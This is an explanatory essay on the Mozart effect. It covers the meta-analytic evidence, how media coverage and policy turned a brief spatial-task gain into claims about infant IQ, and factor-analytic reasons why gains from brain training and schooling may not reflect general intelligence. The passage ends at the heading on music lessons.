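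Steele (2003), in *Do Rats Show a Mozart Effect?*, answered that rats are born deaf, and that even adult rats could not have heard 69% of the notes in the first movement at the volume used. Rauscher and Hinton replied that he was wrong about both the rats' hearing and the notes, and that another laboratory had since replicated the maze result. Steele's other objection, which does not depend on what rats can hear, was that the researchers put each litter in a single group, so differences between litters could look like effects of the music. In any case, exposing rats to music for months, starting before birth, tells us little about how ten minutes of listening affects a student.

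Rauscher's other evidence came from people with epilepsy. The sonata had reportedly reduced abnormal brain activity even in patients who were in a coma and presumably could not enjoy it. This claim also became popular, and *Unfounded authority, underpowered studies, and non-transparent reporting perpetuate the Mozart effect myth* (Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2023) reports the first formal meta-analysis of it. Only eight studies were usable, with 207 participants in total. The average effects on epilepsy and other medical conditions were small, not statistically significant, and probably inflated. Epilepsy is a different outcome from puzzle scores, but these results remove much of the support that the epilepsy evidence gave to the idea that the sonata has a special power.

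By 2006 Rauscher's position had changed. She and Hinton wrote that nothing in the 1993 study indicated that the effect was specific to Mozart, and they acknowledged several studies supporting the view that arousal or mood largely explains the effect.

### How large is the effect?

Chabris's estimate for spatial-temporal tasks was 0.14. A year later, *Listening to music enhances spatial-temporal reasoning* (Hetland, 2000) combined 31 experiments on such tasks, with 2,089 people, and reported an estimate of about 0.50. Both analyses averaged research on the same question, so the difference must come mostly from which comparisons they included.

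Hetland accepted any music lasting 8 to 15 minutes and any control condition that was not expected to improve spatial performance. These criteria allowed relaxation tapes as controls, and Chabris had found much larger effects against relaxation tapes than against silence. Hetland also searched for unpublished studies, which is normally good practice because researchers tend to publish successes and not failures. Of the 26 studies she included, 10 were unpublished. Steele points out that the unpublished work included several studies from Rauscher's laboratory, whose average effect was more than twice as large as that of other laboratories. Hetland had noticed the difference and suggested that Rauscher's procedures might differ in some unidentified way. That is possible, but Steele objects that nobody can check the procedures of studies that are not available to read.

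The largest of these meta-analyses is by Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann (2010), in *Mozart effect-Shmozart effect*, who combined nearly 40 studies with more than 3,000 people. They made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Effect size (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart sonata against silence or a non-musical sound | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Other music against silence or a non-musical sound | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.63 |
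| Mozart sonata against other music | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 |

The third figure is not close to zero, even though the first two are almost the same, because each row averages a different set of studies. The 0.15 may reflect a small effect specific to Mozart, but it could also arise because experimenters have sometimes chosen dull music for the comparison, as with Glass. Pietschnig and colleagues consider the difference negligible.

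They also found signs of *publication bias*, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, and concluded that the estimates should be lower. The studies had about 80 people each. If the true effect were 0.37, a study with two groups of 40 would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and the observed effect would have to be about 0.45 or more to be significant. Every significant result would therefore be an overestimate, and if weaker results stay unpublished, the average of the published ones will be too high. The problem is less severe for studies that test the same people twice, because they need fewer participants. Statistical corrections depend heavily on assumptions about the missing studies, so no single corrected number deserves much confidence.

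Pietschnig and colleagues considered another result more important. Like Hetland, they found clearly larger effects in studies by Rauscher and her colleagues than in studies by other researchers. Her laboratory may have been better at producing the effect, or something in how it ran or analysed its experiments may have exaggerated it. The other laboratories' smaller figures are the better guide to what will happen elsewhere.

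The University of Vienna's *Mozart's music does not make you smarter!* said the meta-analysis exposed the Mozart effect as a "legend". That is right about intelligence and about any benefit specific to Mozart. But readers could conclude that the students' scores never rose, when the analysis found that people performed better on average after music than after silence, though the true difference may be smaller than 0.37.

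The later experiments support only a small advantage for Mozart listeners on paper folding, and perhaps on other demanding tasks, over people who have just sat in silence or listened to a relaxation tape. An effect of 0.37 standard deviations would be about 3 points on a subtest with a standard deviation of 8. That is not far below the 3.56 points that Rauscher and her colleagues measured in 1993, though the true effect is probably smaller than 3 points. Listening to Schubert or a good story seems to help as much as listening to Mozart, and the benefit should fade as soon as the listener's mood and energy return to normal.

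## How a short spatial gain became a general IQ gain in public

The letter of October 1993 reported a gain of 8 or 9 points on spatial tasks, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes in college students. The popular belief has none of these limits. Newspapers had turned the spatial gain into a gain in intelligence by the day the letter appeared, but babies did not become part of the story until years later.

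### The first reports

The Associated Press called Rauscher before she knew her letter was about to appear. According to KPBS, she was soon on the national evening news, television crews came to her house, and she had to hire someone to manage the phone calls.

One of the earliest reports appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on the evening before the letter's publication date. Connor (1993), in *Mozart has the key to raising intelligence*, wrote that ten minutes of Mozart can improve "your intelligence by nearly 10 per cent" and that "anyone" can benefit. He kept the time limit on the gain, but he reported the nine points as a gain in IQ without mentioning spatial puzzles, and he called the students "volunteers".

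Even if the nine-point gain is real, expressing it as a percentage makes no sense, because the IQ scale has no zero that stands for a complete lack of intelligence and its average of 100 is a convention. If the test makers had set the average at 500, the same nine points would be a rise of less than 2%.

The next morning, the Roanoke Times in Virginia ran a Los Angeles Times story on its front page under the title *A Little of Mozart's Genius May Rub Off on Listeners* (1993). According to the story, listening to the sonata "raised the IQ of college students by up to 9 points", and the gain disappeared within 15 minutes. The story did not mention spatial tasks. Nicholas Christenfeld, a psychologist who had not worked on the study, called the result "remarkable, if it is true", because a person's IQ is not supposed to change. His surprise makes sense if the students' full IQs had risen, but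 a brief gain on one kind of puzzle would be much less remarkable.

Rauscher and colleagues had also written that music that is repetitive or lacks complexity might interfere with abstract reasoning. The newspaper expanded this prediction into a warning about "grunge rock" and "minimalist New Age jazz", although the researchers may have offered these examples in interviews. Rauscher received death threats after a television programme made it seem that she believed rock music was bad for the brain.

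A longer version of the story survives in *Mozart's IQ* (Cohen, 1993), a post in which a reader copied it from her local paper to an online discussion group. In this version, other psychologists warn that the study is inconclusive, and the researchers admit that "overanxious parents and educational hucksters" might misuse it. The Roanoke version has neither warning, presumably because an editor needed a shorter story. But the longer version describes the experiment no more accurately. It states that the students took "standard IQ tests" and that each student scored higher after Mozart, though the letter reported only averages.

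The Globe and Mail's *Mozart's piano music the key to higher IQ?* (1993), a short story from the New York Times news service, included all four qualifiers. It described "nonverbal IQ tests of spatial reasoning", explained the folded-paper task, and reported that the subjects were students and that the gain was eight or nine points and temporary. But the question in its headline was about "higher IQ" and the one in its first sentence was about whether Mozart can "improve intelligence", so anyone who stopped reading there saw only the general claim.

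### From students to children

In August 1994 Rauscher and Shaw presented new results at the American Psychological Association's convention. One experiment was the follow-up with college students, which used music by Mozart and Philip Glass. The other involved preschool children. The 19 who had taken eight months of music lessons did much better on a spatial puzzle than 15 similar children who had taken none.

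The convention's press release was titled *Research Findings Show Music Can Enhance Key Component of Human Intelligence*. It consistently refers to "spatial" reasoning, and its account of the 1993 study mentions "spatial IQ scores" and college students, but it omits how long the gain lasted. Its first sentence also mentions lessons and "even simply listening to music" together, so readers could not tell that the benefit of lessons came from months of teaching, while the benefit of listening disappeared in minutes.

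The title is defensible, since spatial reasoning is one component of what intelligence tests measure, but people tend to read "a key component of intelligence" as "intelligence". A nine-point gain in one area of the Stanford-Binet would raise a full-scale IQ by less than three points.

About two weeks after the convention, the music columnist Alex Ross wrote in the New York Times that researchers had determined that "listening to Mozart actually makes you smarter". He included none of the four qualifiers. The column was light-hearted, and its headline was a pun on the antidepressant Prozac, so it would be unfair to judge it as a science report.

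Other writers kept some of the finding's limits but applied it to children instead of the original participants. In December 1995 Newsday reported that Mozart had a short-term effect on the spatial intelligence "of preschoolers". In January 1998 the governor of Georgia, Zell Miller, said that "listening to music at a very early age" affects spatial and temporal reasoning. In July 2001 the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel described "numerous studies" in which the Mozart effect improved the mental performance of schoolchildren "and even infants".

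| Text | 10 to 15 minutes | Spatial tasks | 8 to 9 points | College students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor, October 1993 | Kept | Dropped | Changed to points of general IQ | Changed to "anyone" |
| Roanoke Times, October 1993 | Kept | Dropped | Changed to points of general IQ | Kept |
| The Globe and Mail, October 1993 | Kept, as "temporary" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Convention press release, August 1994 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
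| Newsday, December 1995 | Kept, as "short-term" | Kept | Dropped | Changed to preschoolers |
| Governor Miller, January 1998 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Changed to very young children |
| Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, July 2001 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Changed to schoolchildren and infants |

The table shows that people dropped the qualifiers separately. The two earliest reports left out the spatial tasks but kept the time limit, while Miller did the opposite. The last three rows each describe a single sentence, so the writers may have been more careful elsewhere.

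### What Bangerter and Heath counted

Bangerter and Heath measured how common one of these changes was, the change from students to children and babies. They searched the 50 American newspapers with the largest circulations for phrases such as "Mozart effect", from the day the letter appeared until July 2002, and found 478 articles. For each year, they calculated what share of the articles mentioned college students, children or babies.

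The share of articles that mentioned college students fell from 80% in 1994 to around 30% after 2000. The share that mentioned children jumped between 1994 and 1995 and then stayed near 80%. No article mentioned babies in 1995, but 55% did in 1999. From 1997 onwards, more articles mentioned babies than mentioned college students, the group tested in the experiment.

Bangerter and Heath point out that an article that mentions children is not necessarily mistaken. Reporters had good reason to mention them when writing about the research on music lessons. An article that corrected the popular belief would also count as a mention. In *Researchers Report That Listening to Mozart Won't Improve Intelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 1999, Maugh described parents who had played music to their children in the womb, but he was reporting that the idea had failed. The percentages for the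 first few years also rest on few articles, since most of the coverage came later.

Nobody had tested the effect of listening on babies, but the BBC experiment of 1996 tested thousands of 10- and 11-year-olds and found no advantage for Mozart. Bangerter and Heath therefore overstate when they write that nobody had ever tested the effect on children, and they mention the BBC experiment themselves.

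They did not count how many articles reported a spatial score as general intelligence. We know from the reports of October 1993 that this happened at once, but not how often or whether it became more common.

#### How much coverage the letter received

To measure the letter's success, Bangerter and Heath compared it with other reports that *Nature* published within a month of it and that the same newspapers covered. They followed each report for eight years. The Mozart letter received 11.4 times as many citations as the average for the ten most cited of the other reports, which included one by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

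This difference was small in 1993, when newspapers cited the letter seven times, against an average of 5.8 for the others. But the other reports received on average 90% of their citations in the first year, and the Mozart letter only 9%, which implies a total of nearly 80 for the letter. Bangerter and Heath chose this letter because it had become famous, so the figure of 11.4 describes an extreme case and can't be used to estimate how often a modest finding in psychology becomes a popular belief.

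The number of articles rose briefly whenever a new scientific result came out. It first rose and stayed high in late 1997, after a popular book appeared and as politicians began to take an interest. Coverage increased more than twentyfold. By then most articles already mentioned children, and Bangerter and Heath wonder whether the story had to become one about children before it could spread widely. The timing fits that idea, but the order of events in a single case is weak evidence for a general rule.

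#### Where the story spread

Many psychologists have suggested that rumours spread because they speak to people's worries. To test this idea, Bangerter and Heath calculated how many of every million newspaper articles in each of 34 American states were about the Mozart effect. They looked at two signs of trouble in the schools: low teacher salaries relative to local incomes, and a combination of low test scores and low spending per pupil. Both predicted more coverage, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of each state's population and economy.

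Bangerter and Heath interpret this as a sign of parents' anxiety. If the local schools are weak, a cheap way to help your child at home is attractive. But they did not measure anxiety, and they admit that there are other explanations, such as that people in states with weak schools may be easier to persuade. They think this unlikely, because a less educated state should also be poorer, and they had adjusted for that.

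The pattern may also depend on local politics. Krakovsky (2005) reports that Georgia and Florida were among the states with weak schools and heavy coverage. They were also the two states where politicians took up the Mozart effect in 1998, and newspapers naturally cover their own governor and legislature. With only 34 states in the analysis, these two could affect the result a good deal. Repeating the analysis without them would test this. Heath also told Krakovsky that he remained sceptical about anxiety as a general explanation of urban legends. The Mozart effect offers a solution to a worry, while most legends, such as the one about rat meat in fried chicken, only give people something new to worry about.

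### A book, a CD and a law

The musician Don Campbell published the popular book *The Mozart Effect* in 1997. *The 'Mozart Effect': A Sociological Reappraisal* describes how he trademarked the phrase that year and sold parenting manuals and music compilations under it until he died in 2012. Campbell used the term for the power of music over health, education and well-being in general, a claim too broad for any paper-folding experiment to refute. His products did not depend on the 1993 finding, although they shared its name. In Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, he answered a question about the evidence by referring to a French doctor's work with children who had dyslexia or autism, and added, "I know it improves our ability to be intelligent."

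The *Reappraisal* also suggests why the idea suited America in the 1990s. President George H. W. Bush had declared the decade the "Decade of the Brain", American schools had a long-standing interest in gifted children, and Mozart was the most famous gifted child in history. Nobody has tested this interpretation, but the researchers themselves linked Mozart to childhood talent in their 1995 paper: "We chose Mozart since he was composing at the age of four."

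#### Georgia

On 13 January 1998 Governor Miller asked the Georgia legislature for $105,000 to give every newborn in the state a recording of classical music, or roughly a dollar for each of about 100,000 births a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Governors Look to Children in 1998* (1998) described the proposal as one of many plans for young children that governors of both parties announced that month. Kevin Sack, in *Governor: Beethoven Is for Babies*, reported that Miller played the lawmakers part of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" and asked whether they felt smarter already. Miller also claimed that "no one questions" the effect of early listening on the reasoning behind mathematics, engineering and chess. Sandra Trehub, a psychologist who studied how infants perceive music, told Sack that the evidence did not yet support such a statement.

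Spigel (1998), in *Georgia's Provision of Classical Music for Newborns*, a report requested by a member of Connecticut's legislature, found that Miller had cited a magazine article about two studies to support his proposal. In one, college students briefly gained IQ points after listening to Mozart. In the other, three-year-olds improved at specific spatial skills after keyboard lessons. Miller combined the listening in the first study with the young children in the second, but no study had found that listening to music helps small children to reason. He did not consult the researchers, and Rauscher said that none of her work showed any benefit to children from casual listening.

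Many accounts, including some about the distortion of the Mozart effect, state that Georgia then passed a law, which seems to be wrong. Bangerter and Heath write that the state "passed a bill", and Scientific American that Miller "mandated" the CDs. The Independent dated the law to 1997 and called the governor "she". According to Spigel, however, the legislators were reluctant to pay and did not have to, because Sony offered to supply the recordings free. Viadero (1998), in *Bach to Basics*, likewise reported that lawmakers "balked" and that recording companies covered the cost. Some lawmakers had openly made fun of the plan. Education Week's *State Journal* (1998) opened its report with the question of what the radio host Rush Limbaugh's voice does to infants.

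Sony planned to sell its recording, "Build Your Baby's Brain Through the Power of Music", in shops from August. It included Mozart's "Eine kleine Nachtmusik" and pieces by Vivaldi, Schubert, Bach, Beethoven and Handel. Spigel's list of its contents does not include the sonata from the experiment. By July Miller was telling the Baltimore Sun that music helps children grow a bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, an argument unrelated to the 1993 study.

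Music teachers also repeated the claim. *A Modest Proposal*, published in College Music Symposium in 1998, said that children who listen to classical music very early seem to do better on spatial tests, and added, "This means that they do better in science and math."

#### Florida

The Florida Legislature passed *Senate Bill 660* (1998), which required every state-funded programme for children under five to "include classical music" and at least half an hour of reading a day. The education committee supported the bill even though Harkey (1998) had told legislators, in *Senate Staff Analysis and Economic Impact Statement*, that no body of research showed a direct link between classical music and intellectual development. Harkey did report that studies had linked early music training to spatial and mathematical abilities.

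The law was reasonable in some ways. Playing music to small children is cheap and pleasant, and the law also required that someone read to them. A legislator could vote for it without believing that it would raise anyone's IQ. But because its stated purpose was "brain development", the law gave official support to a claim that the legislature's own staff had found unproven.

#### The refutation

The largest burst of newspaper coverage in the period came in 1999, when *Nature* published the critical papers by Chabris and by Steele and his colleagues. Two books published at about the same time also contributed. One was on Mozart and the brain, by Gordon Shaw, who co-wrote the letter, and the other was by a critic of the idea that the first three years of life determine a child's future.

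In 1993, the Los Angeles Times wrote of raised IQs. Later, when researchers were casting doubt on the finding, it described the original result as an improvement in "reasoning and scores on spatial learning tests".

Coverage declined after 1999, but Bangerter and Heath are not sure that the critics caused this. There may have been little reason to keep telling a story that most people had heard, since over 80% of the people they surveyed in California and Arizona knew something about the Mozart effect. Despite the decline in coverage, the requirement to include classical music was still in the state's statutes in 2012, under the heading *Infants and toddlers in state-funded education and care programs; brain development activities*.

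### Where the exaggeration began

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They looked for claims that went beyond the paper, such as a claim that one thing causes another when the study had shown only that the two go together. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so. Scientists normally approve these releases (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*), so they share the responsibility for exaggeration that people usually blame on journalists. Exaggerated releases did not seem to bring the universities more coverage.

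Their result is a correlation, and an exciting study might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They matched the headlines and main claims of some releases to the strength of the evidence, added a statement about cause and effect to others, did both to a third group and left the rest unchanged. News headlines were more cautious when the releases actually used cautious wording, and journalists did not seem to lose interest. However, the final wording often differed from the version the trial had assigned, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would normally provide.

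Two later studies also point to the press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original comparison with releases from 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), by the same group, reported that universities overstated causes less often after the 2014 study. If press officers changed their habits once somebody pointed out the problem, much of the earlier exaggeration was probably careless rather than deliberate.

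All of this research concerns British health news two decades after the Mozart letter, and none of it measured the step from a specific ability to a general one. But it gives good reason to check where a distortion began before blaming the newsroom. In the Mozart case, part of the distortion began even before the press release stage, in the letter's own sentence about "the IQs of subjects". A reporter who wrote that Mozart had raised the students' IQs by up to nine points was repeating what the scientists had published.

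In a 1999 email, *Discussion of Research*, Rauscher wrote that the exaggerated claims came from media reports and not from the research. She is right about the claims of lasting benefits and the claims about babies. Reporters also added a good deal, including Connor's "anyone" and his percentage, but the IQ points came from the research.

The New York Times news service reported in 1993 that the researchers planned to test preschool children, and in 1994 they said they hoped their results would convince school administrators "of how crucial music instruction is to all children". This was a reasonable thing to say about music lessons, which they had studied. But the same two scientists were now in the news for both a brief effect of listening in adults and a longer effect of lessons in children, and the two effects were easy to confuse. Newsday had confused them by 1995, two years before Campbell's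 book and more than two years before Miller's speech.

The version about children therefore came before Campbell, Sony and Miller. They gave parents something to buy or take home from the hospital, and newspapers a reason to keep writing about it. They also removed the time limit from the public claim for good, since a fifteen-minute improvement in paper folding would be no reason to give a newborn a CD.

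## When a gain on one subtest is a gain in general ability

Parents who played Mozart to a newborn implicitly assumed that anything that raises a score on one part of an intelligence test also raises the general ability behind the whole test. This is sometimes true. When it is, a simple equation gives the changes to expect in a person's other scores, and psychologists have looked for those changes in people who practised memory games, stayed longer at school or took music lessons.

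### Three ways for a score to rise

In the one-factor model, the simplest form of factor analysis, a person's score on a subtest has three parts:

score = loading × general factor + specific ability + error.

The subtest score and the general factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average. A subtest's *loading* is how strongly it depends on the general factor. If the factor rises by some amount, the expected score rises by that amount times the loading, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) explain in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. With a loading of 0.7, people who are one standard deviation above average in the general factor score, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above average on the subtest. The score also depends on specific ability, which might include a trick for keeping track of folds, and on error, which is luck, such as a good guess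 or a misread question.

Researchers can't observe the general factor directly, so they work out the loadings from the correlations between subtests. If the specific abilities and errors are unrelated to each other and to the general factor, the correlation between two subtests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the correlation is 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.40 between vocabulary and paper folding, and 0.35 between arithmetic and paper folding. The loading of vocabulary is then √(0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35) = 0.8, so the loading of arithmetic is 0.7 and that of paper folding is 0.5.

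A simpler example is a battery of ten subtests that each have a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. Any two of them correlate at 0.49, almost the same as the 0.5 that reproduced the published IQs from 1993. The general factor accounts for 49% of the variance in each subtest (0.7 squared), and specific ability and error account for the other 51%.

Suppose a student's paper-folding score rises by 0.45 standard deviations, about how much better the 1993 students did after Mozart than after silence. The gain could have come from a change in any of the three parts.

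| Source of the 0.45 gain | Change in the general factor | Change on each of the other nine subtests | Change in full-scale IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 0.64 | 0.45 | 9 to 10 points |
| Specific ability | 0 | 0 | About 1 point |
| Error | 0 | 0 | About 1 point, probably gone at the next test |

If the whole gain came through the general factor, the factor must have risen by 0.45 / 0.7 = 0.64 standard deviations. Because the other subtests depend on the same factor, each should also rise by 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.45. If the student only got better at paper folding, the general factor hasn't changed and the other scores should stay the same.

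The last column is based on the total of the ten scores, which has a standard deviation of √(10 + 90 × 0.49) = 7.36. A rise of 0.45 on all ten adds 4.5 to the total, or 4.5 / 7.36 = 0.61 standard deviations. That is 9.8 points on the IQ scale used in 1993, where a standard deviation is 16 points, and 9.2 on scales where it is 15. The same rise on paper folding alone adds a tenth as much.

The paper-folding score is the same in all three cases, so measuring it more carefully cannot distinguish them. Repeating the test helps to reveal luck, and in a group average good and bad luck mostly cancel out. But distinguishing a lasting gain in specific ability from a gain in general ability requires measuring the other subtests.

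Those other subtests also have to be varied. The one-factor model leaves out abilities that some subtests share and others don't, such as skill with shapes. If scores on matrices and pattern analysis had risen along with paper folding, the students might have improved only at spatial tasks. Only a subtest like vocabulary or arithmetic could have shown whether the gain extended beyond those tasks.

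### Differences between people and changes within one person

If Anna scores 0.45 standard deviations higher than Ben on paper folding, and we know nothing else about them, our best guess is that she is 0.49 × 0.45 = 0.22 standard deviations ahead on vocabulary. The guess is less than 0.45 because some of her lead is probably due to specific ability or luck. But if Ben then closes the gap by practising paper folding for a month, we have no reason to expect his vocabulary to rise by 0.22, because the practice may have changed only his specific ability.

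Borsboom and colleagues make a more radical version of this argument. They point out that psychologists usually fit factor models to the scores of many people who each took the tests once. Such a model can support the claim that differences in general intelligence cause differences in scores between people, but it contains no information about what produces any one person's score.

Borsboom and colleagues use the example that a less intelligent Einstein would have done worse on an IQ test. Our evidence for this is that less intelligent people score lower, which supports a claim about somebody else taking the test in his place, not about a change in Einstein's own mind. With height, being taller than other people and becoming taller have the same effect, because Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man. They argue that nobody has shown this for intelligence.

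They also cite a simulation of people who differed in how their abilities were organised. One person's scores followed a single factor over time, another's followed two, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores from a single moment, a model with only one or two factors still fitted very well. A general factor can therefore appear in comparisons between people even if most of those people's own scores don't follow a single factor over time.

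Weinberger (2015) objected that a factor that causes anything must do so within individual people. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credited Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. The dispute matters less than it seems for interpreting a gain, because even if a general factor operates inside each person, a correlation between people can't show whether a month of practice changes it.

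### Measurement invariance

Researchers who have several subtests can test for *measurement invariance*, which is better than comparing the gains by eye. Measurement invariance means that people with the same general ability get the same average score on each subtest, regardless of which group they belong to or when they take it. To test for it, researchers fit the one-factor model to the scores from before and after training. They require each subtest to keep the same loading and baseline (the expected score of someone with average general ability), and check whether the model still fits.

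If the general factor rises by 0.64, the three subtests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 should rise by 0.51, 0.45 and 0.32. If the actual gains match this pattern, a change in the general factor can explain them all. If arithmetic rises by 0.45 and the other two don't change, no change in the general factor can explain this pattern. A person of average general ability now scores higher on arithmetic than before, so the baseline has shifted and the subtest no longer measures general ability in quite the same way.

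The *Flynn effect* is the rise in average intelligence test scores over the twentieth century. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) cites a meta-analysis which found that the abilities that improved most over time tended to have lower loadings on the general factor. A rise in the general factor would have produced the opposite pattern. Scores can therefore rise on many tests at once without a matching rise in general ability.

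Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A small study may not detect a shifted baseline, and greater alertness or effort could raise all the scores in roughly the expected proportions.

Estimating the factor itself also protects against mistaking a chance rise on one subtest for a general gain. In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, people practised using *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Afterwards, the change in their scores ranged from a fall of 0.33 standard deviations on one test of acquired knowledge to a rise of 0.21 on another. The estimated change in the factor behind those tests was −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. A researcher who had given only the test with the largest rise would have reported a gain in intelligence.

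### Brain training

Commercial brain-training programs are meant to improve thinking in general through practice at a few tasks. In *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Owen and colleagues tested this with 11,430 adults who trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, and another practised a wider range of tasks, including memory, attention and mathematics. A control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups got better at the tasks they practised, but the gains did not carry over to untrained tests of reasoning, memory and learning, even those that resembled the training.

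One critic objected that four hours of practice over six weeks was too little. According to Scientific American's *No gain from brain training*, Owen answered that people had done anything from two sessions to several hundred, and that he saw no difference between the extremes. This supports his conclusion, but people chose how much to train, so those who kept going may have differed from those who stopped. *Online games training aging brains* also questions his negative conclusion. It reports modest gains in reasoning after older adults played cognitive training games, but no benefit on six measures of task switching, memory span and divided attention. A gain in reasoning alone is not strong evidence when the study used so many measures.

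The most recent large meta-analysis, Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene's *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024), combined studies of computerised training in healthy young and middle-aged adults and separated the tests by how closely they resembled the practised tasks. The benefits shrank quickly as the tests became less like the training.

| What the test measured | People | Average gain over controls | 95% confidence interval |
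|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks very similar to the training | 1,521 | 1.14 | 0.64 to 1.63 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 3,737 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Fluid intelligence | 2,729 | 0.007 | −0.11 to 0.12 |

*Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. If the gain of 1.14 had come through a general factor, and all the tests loaded equally on it, fluid intelligence should also have risen by 1.14. The three averages come from partly different studies, and results for the most similar tasks varied a great deal, but the gap is far too large for either to matter much. Nearly all of the 1.14 must be specific to the practised kind of task.

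The gain of 0.18 on other working-memory tasks is harder to interpret. People may have improved their working memory slightly, or they may have learned techniques that work on several memory tests. Rodas and colleagues also checked whether studies with larger memory gains found larger gains in fluid intelligence, but found no such relationship. They note that a small improvement in memory might not visibly change reasoning.

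*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) covered more kinds of training and people. It combined ten meta-analyses on far transfer, which is transfer to tasks that have little in common with the training. The programs included working-memory exercises, video games, chess and music lessons. Across 233 samples, people who had trained did better than controls on tasks unlike their training, by about 0.12 standard deviations.

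However, many of the controls had done nothing, and people who have spent weeks on a training program may try harder on the final test. A fairer comparison uses an *active control group*, whose members spend their time on another demanding activity. With these controls, the average benefit fell to 0.04, and to 0.00 after a correction for publication bias.

Sala and colleagues conclude that the answer is "a single number: zero" and that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition". They got zero partly because they generally used the estimate closest to zero where the corrections disagreed and gave no clear sign of a benefit. But the uncorrected results are also evidence against a large effect. The average across all the studies with active controls was 0.03, with a confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.07, and even 0.07 would be only about one IQ point.

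That is an average, and groups with little evidence could be exceptions. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* reviewed trials with people who had mild cognitive impairment and found no convincing sign of a lasting benefit. But only four or five trials followed people for at least twelve weeks after training, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

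Everyday users of brain training do not seem to think better either. Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, analysed data from 60,222 people and found that users had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. Since nobody assigned them to train, people worried about their memory may have been more likely to start. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports one with 103 healthy older adults. Those who used a commercial app for three months improved on every task they trained on, but gained no more than an active control group on other tests.

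#### Why reasoning scores sometimes rise

Some early experiments found higher fluid-intelligence scores after memory training. Such tests usually have high loadings on the general factor, but a gain on one of them isn't necessarily mostly general. Even with a loading of 0.8, 36% of the variance in scores comes from specific ability and error, and a gain can come entirely from that part.

For *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (2015), Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg tracked the eye movements of 35 people who took Raven's matrices in two separate sessions. Changes in how people looked over the puzzles, which reveal changes in strategy, accounted for about a third of the variance in how much their scores improved. Once the researchers removed this part, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out any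 other gain, but the result shows that people can raise their score on a classic intelligence test by learning how to approach its puzzles.

Repeating a whole battery can also raise scores on many subtests at once. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, volunteers took a full intelligence test before and after six weeks of memory training. Several of their scores rose, which could have looked like a gain in general ability. But scores rose by about as much among people who had practised something else or nothing, so the gains probably came from having taken the tests before. To show a gain in general ability, researchers therefore need to measure the other subtests in a control group too.

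### Schooling

Education is a much larger intervention than six weeks of memory games, and it does raise IQ scores. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in how long they had to stay at school. Each extra year of school added an estimated 3.7 IQ points.

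Ritchie and colleagues tested whether schooling raises general ability or only scores on particular tests. They used data on 1,091 people from Scotland who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. They compared three models, all of which accounted for the score at 11. In the first, schooling affected the later tests only by raising the general factor. In the second, it also affected some tests directly. In the third, it had only direct effects on particular tests.

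The model with only direct effects fitted best. Schooling was linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story. A person with one standard deviation more schooling, or about 1.1 years, scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the story test than the general factor alone would predict. The other three tests, which involve holding items in mind, showed no direct link. If schooling had raised the general factor, scores on these tests should have risen too, because they also depend on that factor.

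This is good evidence that schooling improves some abilities more than others, but it doesn't rule out a small general effect. All three models fitted the data well, and in one of the researchers' checks, the model with both general and specific effects came very close to the best-fitting model. The participants also took only one test in childhood and the next almost sixty years later, so an early general benefit could have faded in between, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge.

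*Contribution of IQ in young adulthood to the associations of education* found that older people with more education scored higher on a general factor, even after adjustment for their earlier IQ. Education accounted for 7.6% of the differences in these scores before the adjustment and 3.6% after it. But a link between education and the general factor can appear even if schooling improves scores only on particular tests. Ritchie and colleagues also found a link when their model allowed no direct effects of education on individual tests, because the model could then represent improvements on seven of the ten tests only as a general improvement.

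Someone who remembers and reasons better after an extra year at school has gained something useful, whether or not the gain extends to every mental task.

### Music lessons

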